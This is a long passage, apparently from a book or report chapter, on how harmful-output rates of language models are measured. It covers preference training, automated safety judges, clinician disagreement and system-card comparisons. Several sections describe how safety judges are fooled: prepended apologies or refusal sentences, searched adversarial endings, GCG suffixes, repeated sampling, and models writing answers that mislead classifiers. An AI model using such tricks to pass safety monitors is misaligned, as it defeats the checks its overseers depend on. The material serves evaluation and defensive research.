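A model can also learn the wrong thing from preference labels if the preferred and rejected responses come from different sources. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on response pairs built from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model under training wrote the rejected one. In another, the model under training wrote all the responses and a separate reward model picked the best and worst.

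When models were trained on GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. In direct preference optimisation, the loss starts at log 2 (about 0.69) and approaches zero as the model learns to favour the preferred responses over the rejected ones. A very low loss therefore shows that the model can tell the two groups apart, but not that it is safe. The models trained on GPT-4o's answers had much higher attack success rates than those trained on their own responses, whose loss fell slowly.

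The researchers attribute this to differences in style. A linear classifier could easily separate GPT-4o's answers from the smaller model's, so training could succeed by favouring GPT-4o's wording whether or not an answer was safe. These stylistic cues are weaker when both responses come from the same model. The different pairing methods gave similar results on general knowledge and reasoning tests, so those tests would not have revealed the safety problem.

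GPT-4o also judged the attacks, rating 100 responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. It had written some of the training data, but the models trained on its answers looked worse, the opposite of what a preference for its own style should produce. The exact rates are still uncertain because the sample was small and the threshold was strict.

*More is Less* supports training a model on its own responses, but it does not support letting the model judge them. In the safest version, an outside reward model chose the best and worst responses.

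### When self-generated labels are acceptable

Training labels can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because what matters is the behaviour they produce, which can be measured afterwards. The labels used for that measurement have no such later check. Self-generated labels are therefore acceptable for training if a different source measures the outcome and developers first compare a sample of the labels with human labels on the same type of text. Developers should report that comparison by topic, along with the cases the labeller failed to label.

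The outside check must be able to find harm that the labeller misses. A held-out model helps, but it may miss the same harm, so people should read a random sample of the responses that the labeller marked safe. If they read 300 and find no harm, and their judgements are correct, the true rate of harm among responses marked safe is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful responses only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049).

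The same people should also label responses from the starting model, because a sample from the trained model alone can't show how much harmful output fell. They shouldn't know which model wrote each response. They should also read answers to harmless prompts, where training may have a larger effect than on harmful ones.

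## Safety judges checked against human labels

Few developers can pay people to read every response, so the outside check is usually another automatic judge, such as a trained classifier or a prompted language model. Either kind avoids the leniency that models show towards text presented as their own. But a judge's counts are useful only if it agrees with people about the responses that preference training produces, and many judges don't.

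### Judges that reward an apology

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), of the AI company Cohere, tested 11 language models as judges of which of two responses was safer. They started with 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. They then made five changes that should not affect safety. They put an apology before a response, cited an invented source, added a closing offer of further help, reworded the text at greater length, or swapped the order of the two responses.

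The apology had the most striking effect. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Change in win rate when one model always apologises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 points |
| Llama 3 70B | +66% | +6 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46% | +4 points |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

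For the first column, the judge compared a response with a copy of itself that opened with an apology. Nothing else differed, so the correct verdict was a tie. The net preference is the share of comparisons in which the judge called the apologetic copy safer, minus the share in which it chose the original. (The paper's text puts the largest effect at 98%, its table at 97%.)

This test exaggerates the effect of an apology on an ordinary comparison, because the two responses differ in little else. For the second column, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added an apology to every response from one of them. This changed the win rate by at most 15 points. That is still a lot for a safety comparison, since for the idealised judge described earlier, a 15-point change in win rate corresponds to a 30-point difference in harm.

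Swapping the order of the responses changed win rates by up to 29 points, but an evaluator can largely cancel this shift by judging every pair in both orders. Longer wording had little effect.

If a judge treats apologies as a sign of safety, preference training that changes a model's tone can raise its safety score without making its answers safer. Refusals often begin with an apology, so the judge will be right about most refusals but wrong when a model apologises and then helps anyway. Beaver-v1's partly harmful answer about murder weapons followed a similar pattern.

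High agreement with human labels does not prove that a judge is measuring safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge may agree with the labels only because it has learned to spot apologies. In their data, the judges agreed with the majority of three human raters on 62% to 71% of pairs, and on fewer than 60% of the pairs about self-harm. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but apologies swayed GPT-4 Turbo more than any other judge.

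These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. The weakness also appears outside pairwise comparisons. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that minor changes which left the content equally harmful could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

### Opposite errors from classifiers and prompted judges

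Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges that label one response at a time, as measuring a harmful-output rate requires. The judges labelled 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and their labels were compared with the majority label of three human annotators. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small general models given a short rubric. The sensitivities below come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from its figures.

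| Judge | Sensitivity | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

All four judges scored the same responses, but their harmful-output rates ranged from 3% to 53%. The classifier flagged too many responses, while the prompted judges missed between about a third and nearly all of the harm. Precision doesn't measure missed harm. 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's flags were correct, but it flagged only about 50 responses, while people had marked about 270 as harmful. Yang Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision when a judge over-flags, but this cannot recover harm that the judge never flagged.

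Yang Gao then added harmless text around responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Adding one refusal sentence at the start reversed 39% of Phi-3.5-mini's verdicts, 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 88% of Qwen2.5-3B's (the last figure rests on only 16 responses), compared with 0.4% of the classifier's. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal sentence had misled one of the people as well.

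A developer using Phi-3.5-mini as the judge could mistake such a change in wording for a large improvement. The judge originally flagged about 216 of the 596 responses, or 36%. If training only put a refusal sentence in front of every harmful answer, the judge would miss another 68 and the reported rate would drop to 25%, even though the answers would be just as harmful as before.

The classifier resisted added sentences, but an attack that used its weights to search for a misleading ending reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Ordinary preference training does not search a judge's weights this way, but training against a classifier's score also rewards any output the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

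The prompted judges were small models running at reduced numerical precision, and Yang Gao did not tune their rubric, so larger current models may do far better. The classifier also had an advantage, because the 596 responses came from the set that HarmBench used to validate it.

### Near-chance accuracy on responses already flagged

The same classifier did much worse in another study. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, concluded that safety judges perform on average only slightly better than a coin flip when someone is attacking the model. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), either directly or through one of four automated attack methods. People rated the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

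For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared four judges with the human labels: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Yang Gao's test, was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the threshold between harmless and harmful didn't help. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

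These accuracies do not carry over to a model's ordinary output, because people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already marked harmful. Most attack attempts fail, and the researchers did not want to spend their labelling budget on thousands of plain refusals. But plain refusals are the easiest responses to classify. Without them, every harmless response in the set is one that the fifth judge misclassified, and other judges may well misclassify it too.

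Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful, and the first judge flags 40 of these and 140 of the harmless ones. A second judge correctly labels 80% of the harmful responses, 99% of the harmless responses that the first judge passed, and only 30% of the harmless responses that the first judge flagged. The second judge is right 55% of the time on an equal mix of harmful and harmless flagged responses. It is right 88% of the time on all 1,000 responses.

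Even so, the second judge would flag about 146 responses, giving a rate of 14.6% when the true rate is 5%. A judge can therefore have respectable overall accuracy but near-chance accuracy on flagged responses, and produce a rate almost three times the true one.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) instead drew a random sample of 185 responses from 6,830 replies to harmful requests, with the sample spread evenly over 36 combinations of model and test configuration. Two judges matched the final human labels for unsafe compliance on 178 and 177 of the 185, but they still overstated the harm. Their agreement statistics imply that people marked 15 responses unsafe, while the judges marked 20 and 21. The models and prompts also differed from those in the coin-flip study, so sampling may not explain all of the difference between the two studies' results.

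The coin-flip paper also contains conflicting figures. It describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the dataset and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages appear to be reversed, since the counts make 22% of the responses harmful and the paper says elsewhere that responses become fewer as the ratings rise from harmless to harmful. The paper's abstract gives the total as 6,642, but its list of contributions gives 6,442. The two batches of labels add up to 6,642, which is also the figure in the abstract on the ICML conference site.

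After correcting the swapped percentages, people judged only about 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged to be harmful. This figure is StrongREJECT's precision, so selecting only flagged responses does not distort it, though it depends on the mix of models and attacks. It is the study's most useful result for anyone reading published rates.

False alarms distort results most when an evaluator samples many responses to a prompt and counts the prompt as broken if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, a model that never produces harm has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 1,000 responses (1 − 0.999^1000). One attack in the study uses up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

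### Useless answers and other sources of error

Some apparent errors come from the definition of harm. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model complied, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Under a definition that requires real danger, fewer than 22% of the flagged responses would count as harmful. They also cite research in which models fooled safety classifiers with answers that sounded harmful but were deliberately misleading. A model that learned to do this during preference training might become less dangerous while its measured harmful-output rate stayed high.

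An evaluator can judge separately whether a response complies with a request and whether it is dangerous. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the judgment into stages, including refusal, "legitimization" and "enablement", and then applies a rule specific to each type of hazard.

Audits of other judges have found both false alarms and missed harmful responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. By their labels, the judge had flagged 43 safe responses as harmful, often because of the topic, and had missed 3 harmful ones. The researchers infer that their attack success rates are upper limits and that they have, if anything, underestimated their method's benefit. The second inference holds if the judge makes such errors equally often before and after the method is applied. If the method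 also removes the topic words that trigger false alarms, the benefit could be overestimated.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports the opposite tendency. In a sample of 270 responses, its judge missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones. The paper divides both counts by all 270 responses, which gives error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, and concludes that the judge is rarely too strict. But the paper's precision figure implies that roughly 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. At these rates, false alarms would outnumber misses on a safer model, where most responses are harmless.

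Errors also depend on which model wrote the response. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared Llama Guard with human labels on five models. Raw agreement was 93% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 77% and 79% for the other four. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 for Qwen3-8B and 0.15 for DeepSeek-7B. Checking a judge on one model's responses is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another's.

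### What extra judges add

A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Independent judges have ρ = 0, which gives n. As a panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

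The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three recent models from different companies, on 300 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.60, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. A panel of 11, combining six leading models with five small open ones, was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges, and its majority vote was right on 71% of pairs. The effective number of judges measures how much independent information the votes contain, but does not predict the majority vote's accuracy.

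Correlated errors greatly weaken the evidence from two judges that agree. Take two judges that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and suppose that 2% of responses are harmful. As the earlier precision table showed, a flag from one of them is right 27% of the time. If the judges erred independently, they would both flag a harmless response 0.25% of the time, and a response that both flagged would be harmful in 87% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, they would both flag a harmless response 3.1% of the time:

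0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031.

A double flag would then be right in only 36% of cases. (This borrows the 0.6 from preference judgments and applies it to harmful and harmless responses alike.)

For the same reason, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. That task did not involve safety, but in the coin-flip study, there were also several requests out of 100 on which the four safety judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

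Choosing judges with opposite weaknesses helps more than adding similar ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel from Command R Plus, which was the least sensitive to most of the changes they tested, and two models with opposite biases about the order of responses. The panel was less sensitive than most single judges and than two larger panels, but apologies and response order still affected it.

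When several judges label the same response, counting it as harmful if any judge flags it catches more harm but raises more false alarms than requiring every judge to agree. Under either rule, harmful responses that all the judges miss go uncounted.

### Choosing responses for people to read

People can find such harm only by reading responses that the judges passed as safe, which the coin-flip study left out.

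Suppose a judge flags 400 of 10,000 responses, and people read a random 200 of the flagged responses and a random 200 of the rest. They find 120 harmful responses in the first sample and 2 in the second. That suggests 240 harmful responses among the 400 flagged and 96 among the 9,600 passed as safe, so the judge would have missed about 29% of the harmful responses. But the estimate of 96 is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases. The 95% interval for the rate of harm in the second group runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which means roughly 12 to 340 missed responses, and the judge's sensitivity could be from about 41% to 95%.

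*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports this difficulty with an automatic scanner for flawed test runs. The researchers aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, but they struggled to find 100 confirmed problems, and their estimates of sensitivity stayed imprecise.

People use their time better if they read more of the responses where missed harm is likely. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out the conditions for doing this without biasing the result. The evaluator divides all the responses into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's result by that group's share of all responses. The groups can be based on a model's stated confidence even if that confidence is badly calibrated, because the estimate's validity comes from the random sampling.

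Useful groups for a safety audit include responses with scores near the judge's threshold, responses on which judges disagree, and long responses that open with a refusal. Responses that the judge processed only in part should form a separate group. Yang Gao's judges received only the first 512 tokens of each response, and in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) the judge's software cut off the end of any response that was too long. Responses that every judge confidently passed must still have some chance of selection, because leaving them out would amount to assuming that they are all harmless.

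A before-and-after comparison needs a separate human-labelled sample from each model, to show whether the judge's errors changed along with the model. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applied this kind of check to four versions of an image-based attack, using 250 human labels. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones raised the estimated success rate by 7.2 points in one version and lowered it by 3.4 in another. The gap between the two therefore changed by 10.6 points, which is more than many reported safety improvements. The study's main conclusions still held, because the differences behind them were large enough.

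Existing human labels may not cover new kinds of response. The MLCommons benchmark calibrated its judges on 859 human-labelled responses from only 15 starting prompts, and added two of its attacks after the labelling had finished. Preference training creates the same problem whenever it produces a new style of answer, so each new model needs some new labels.

The human labels need checking too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers checked 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They agreed with the judge on 18 (21%). Because they checked only disagreements, they could not find cases where the judge and the first labeller had made the same mistake. An audit can look for those cases by including some responses on which the two agreed.

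## Mental-health and clinical safety: when expert labels disagree

Audits of automatic judges treat human labels as correct. This is harder to justify when qualified people disagree about which response is safe, as they often do about replies to users in distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports large safety gains after an early October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. The results cover three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those in which the user seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

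### Three measurements of one update

| Type of conversation | Undesired responses, live traffic | Undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Desired responses, automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% before, 97% after |

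The columns use different baselines. The live-traffic estimates and automated tests compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians' results cover 1,814 ratings across the three categories.

In the automated tests, undesired responses fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. The clinicians found a smaller improvement in every category, even though they were comparing the new model with an older one. They may have rated harder conversations, or noticed faults that the automated graders missed.

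Disagreement among the clinicians could also have made the improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI reports that they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, but these figures are not corrected for chance. If each clinician marked 30% of responses undesired, two of them would agree 58% of the time by chance alone, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.31 and 0.45. Suppose every response has a correct label and each clinician mislabels 15% of responses at random, which gives about 75% agreement. A true fall in undesired responses from 30% to 5% would then look like a fall from 36% to 18.5%, so an 83% reduction would appear as 49%.

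### What the definition of "undesired" settles

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing ideal and undesired responses. It used them both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated results are self-labelled safety scores. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. More than 170 clinicians helped in at least one way, such as writing ideal responses or rating the models. OpenAI doesn't say how many did both, so the clinicians' ratings may not be fully independent of the training material either.

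The live-traffic figures count responses that "do not fully comply" with the guides, which is different from counting harmful responses. OpenAI trains the model to encourage real-world connections when a user seems too attached to it. A friendly reply that leaves this out might count as undesired without harming anyone. A reply that follows the guide could also discourage a user from seeking help in a way the guide doesn't cover.

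Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on the criterion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini on mental-health conversations. The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.03 with GPT-4o to 8.95 out of 10 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for safe advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. In a scenario about panic attacks, the safe-advice score fell from 9.68 to 7.64.

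### The missing starting rate

A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but it gives no starting rate of undesired responses in live traffic. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used OpenAI's results on hard test conversations instead. It assumed that about 20% of ChatGPT's responses in real conversations of this kind were undesired in August and September 2025, and 8% from October. Those estimates are probably much too high, because OpenAI chose test conversations likely to produce bad responses and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

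Other changes may also have contributed to the live-traffic reductions. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Its estimate for suicide and self-harm explicitly covers "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model.

Hard test prompts can exaggerate an improvement even when everyone agrees on the labels. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all prompts, but share only half of those failures. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time, although neither is better overall. Choosing prompts this way could explain part of a rise from 27% to 92%, but probably not all of it.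 Adding prompts chosen at random, or chosen because the new model fails on them, would help separate the effect of selection from real improvement.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also leaves out the starting rates. In long test conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. A 50% relative gain could be a rise from 40% to 60% safe, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. Since the final rate can't exceed 100%, at most two-thirds of responses in the long suicide and self-harm conversations were safe before the change.

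Outside tests of the GPT-5 family have had mixed results. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) put four models through simulated crises. GPT-5 did best, with 91.9% of its responses in suicide scenarios counted as improving the situation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used prompts meant to draw out enabling or harmful content about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave harmful responses 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. Neither study isolates the effect of the October update, but the second suggests that a later version can do worse than an earlier one on the same prompts.

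### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

OpenAI's agreement figures don't show whether the clinicians made random mistakes or held different views of good care. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined this question with three certified psychiatrists. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented prompts. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists independently rated all 360 responses on eight factors, using five-point scales with written descriptions. They didn't know which model had written each response.

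The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or from inconsistency. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and an ICC of 0 means the ratings give no information about which responses are better. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor.

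| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Active listening (the highest) | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All eight factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

Less than 9% of the variation in boundary ratings reflected differences between responses. Psychiatrist C rated 92% of the responses 2, while psychiatrist A used only 3, 4 and 5. In an interview, C said that to get a high rating, the model had to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. If ratings below 3 counted as undesired, the rate of undesired responses would be zero by A's ratings and at least 92% by C's, for the same responses.

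Suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed topics. The psychiatrists' ratings differed from their shared average by 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and by 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, but the figure in their table was marginally higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602.

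ICC can be low even when raters nearly agree. If almost all the responses are equally good, even small differences between raters will be large relative to the variation between responses, and will lower the ICC. This may have happened with the harm factors, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of their scales. Its methods section defines 5 as the best rating, whereas its results treat high ratings as signs of greater harm. Rater C's average was 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. If 5 was the best rating, C considered most of the responses nearly harmless, and the paper is wrong to conclude that C saw them as more dangerous than the others did.

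The boundaries result doesn't depend on that question, and the interviews support the claim that the psychiatrists applied different standards. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, while Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and not try again. But the psychiatrists rated each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States also can't represent the whole profession.

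### Preferences that carry no safety signal

Asking experts which of two responses they prefer avoids differences in how they use a scale, but it mixes safety with everything else they value. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied clinicians who chose the better of two answers to a medical question and also rated both answers on separate criteria. The full dataset has 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians, mostly about areas of medicine other than psychiatry. For 5,168 of these choices, the researchers could compare each clinician's preference with the same clinician's ratings:

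| Criterion | Preferred answer rated worse | Rated worse or equal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

Depending on the safety criterion, clinicians gave 39% to 46% of their votes to an answer they had rated no better than the other. In most of these cases, they had rated the two answers equally. When they rated the answers differently for harmlessness, they preferred the more harmless one about 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). In 19.8% of votes, the preferred answer was rated no better on any of the available criteria.

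Ties in safety matter because the reward model is still trained to score the chosen answer higher. If two answers are equally safe and the clinician chose the clearer one, the reward model learns to reward clarity. The language model can then get a higher reward by writing more clearly without becoming any safer. Elhassan and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results show how this could happen rather than how often it does. The 54% of votes that favoured the more harmless answer would still push training towards safety.

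The data also don't show that clinicians valued presentation over safety, although the researchers concluded that surface features slightly outweighed safety in the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588 on a measure of how well they predicted the votes, and accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. But all the features together scored only 0.731, so the two sets largely overlap. Completeness can also matter for safety, as when an answer leaves out a warning sign.

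### Two automated judges of the same conversations

Replacing clinicians with language models as judges doesn't settle what counts as harm. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini played a therapy client and tried to lead eight models into harmful replies, revising its approach up to five times. It also scored the replies from 1 to 5. A score of 2 or more counted as harmful, although the judging instructions label a 2 "minimal concern". By this measure, the attacks succeeded between 91.4% and 99.7% of the time.

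To check whether GPT-4o-mini favoured models from its own family, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same replies. The two judges agreed on 61.9% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.3% from GPT-3.5 and 40.6% from Llama 3.1 8B. For five of the eight models, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, though three of those results are based on fewer than 70 replies each.

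Lee and colleagues argue that favouritism would have produced higher agreement on OpenAI's models. Agreement was not higher, so they attribute the remaining disagreement to real differences in how the models behaved. But if GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards GPT-3.5 and Gemini were not, the judges would probably agree less about GPT-3.5's replies. Also, both judges saw the same replies, so differences between the models might explain why agreement varied between models, but not why the judges gave the same reply different labels. A better test of favouritism would compare how often each judge flagged each model's replies, with human labels for reference.

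Nor is 50% necessarily the level expected by chance. If the judges flag shares a and b of the replies independently, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which equals 50% only if at least one of them flags exactly half. If one flagged 90% and the other 40%, chance agreement would be 42%, close to the result for Llama. The judges might therefore be setting different thresholds for harm, which would give very different harmful-output rates for the same conversations.

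In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts on 86.8% and 80.0% of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 and 0.39 because the experts considered most of the sample harmful. The published statistics imply that the first expert marked 82 of 91 replies harmful, so a judge that flagged everything would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini flagged 5 of the 9 replies that this expert considered harmless, and 14 of the 23 that the other did. These samples are small, but such a high false-alarm rate would greatly inflate the attack results, since the search stops as soon as the judge flags a reply. With a 60% false-alarm rate, five independent attempts against a harmless model would produce at least one flag 99% of the time.

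### What better labelling can fix

Clearer rubrics help when raters understand a question differently. A rule that every response must state that the user is talking to an AI would probably have removed much of the gap between psychiatrists A and C on boundaries, but it would also have imposed C's standard on A. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would resolve such differences, and warn that it might only produce conformity. A rubric can still make the labels repeatable and, if the developer publishes it, let outsiders see which standard the developer chose.

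Adding raters reduces random error but doesn't resolve disagreement about standards. If the new raters resembled the first three, averaging the ratings of 14 psychiatrists would raise the ICC for harm severity to about 0.76, a level usually called excellent. But the average would reflect only that group's mix of views, and a group with a different mix could produce a different result.

Reporting the spread of labels shows disagreement that a majority vote hides. Suppose that before training, all three raters mark the same 30 of 100 responses undesired. After training, all three mark 10, and a single rater marks another 20. By majority vote, the rate falls from 30% to 10%, but the share of responses that at least one rater considers undesired stays at 30%. Publishing both figures shows that the raters agree on fewer failures and now disagree about 20 responses. Jafari and colleagues suggest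 that experts state their clinical approach before rating, so that readers can see which views led to the disagreement. They also recommend using strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious behaviour by the model.

Separate safety labels, like those collected for Safe RLHF, address the ties in preference data by preventing a reward for clarity from being mistaken for a gain in safety. Elhassan and colleagues tried a smaller correction, reversing a clinician's vote when the rejected answer had a higher rating for harmlessness or accuracy. This removes direct contradictions but leaves the much more common ties unchanged. Experts still disagree about safety when they label it separately, as the low ICC for severity of harm shows.

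When the same experts rate a model before and after training, the developer can report each expert's result separately. A strict rater and a lenient one will give different rates, but if both find a large reduction, the improvement doesn't depend on whose standard is used. But a rater who gives almost every response a 2, as C did for boundaries, may register no improvement even when the model has improved in ways other psychiatrists would recognise.

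## Comparing published rates for successive models

Developers publish many of their harmful-output rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A card usually puts the new model's results beside its predecessor's, and readers naturally treat the difference as progress. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this conclusion is justified only if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

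Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. In the earlier notation, the true rates r of the old and new models must use the same definition of harm, the same distribution of prompts and the same way of counting failures. The researchers' example of incoherence is a medical study that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, a problem that enrolling more patients would not fix.

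Measurement validity means that each published rate is a good estimate of its own r. The prompts must represent the intended distribution, and the judge must apply the definition correctly to both models' responses.

Two models' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. If the prompts have leaked into the new model's training data, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for both models. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

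### One attempt or 392

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B shows how a difference in counting can be mistaken for a difference in harm. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Generation exploitation varies the sampling settings without changing the request. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for generation exploitation.

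GCG had one chance per prompt to produce a harmful response, while generation exploitation had 392, because its developers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings and then judged the most promising one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99^392). The two percentages therefore don't show which attack is better.

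Chouldechova and colleagues' own sampling experiment, mentioned earlier, shows how repetition creates such gaps. At most temperatures, the 13B model's rate per response hardly changed, but the share of the 100 prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 climbed. Raising the temperature made harmful responses less likely for many prompts, but it also moved other prompts from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance becomes a large one over 49 attempts. (The 7B model's single-response rate did rise more clearly with temperature.)

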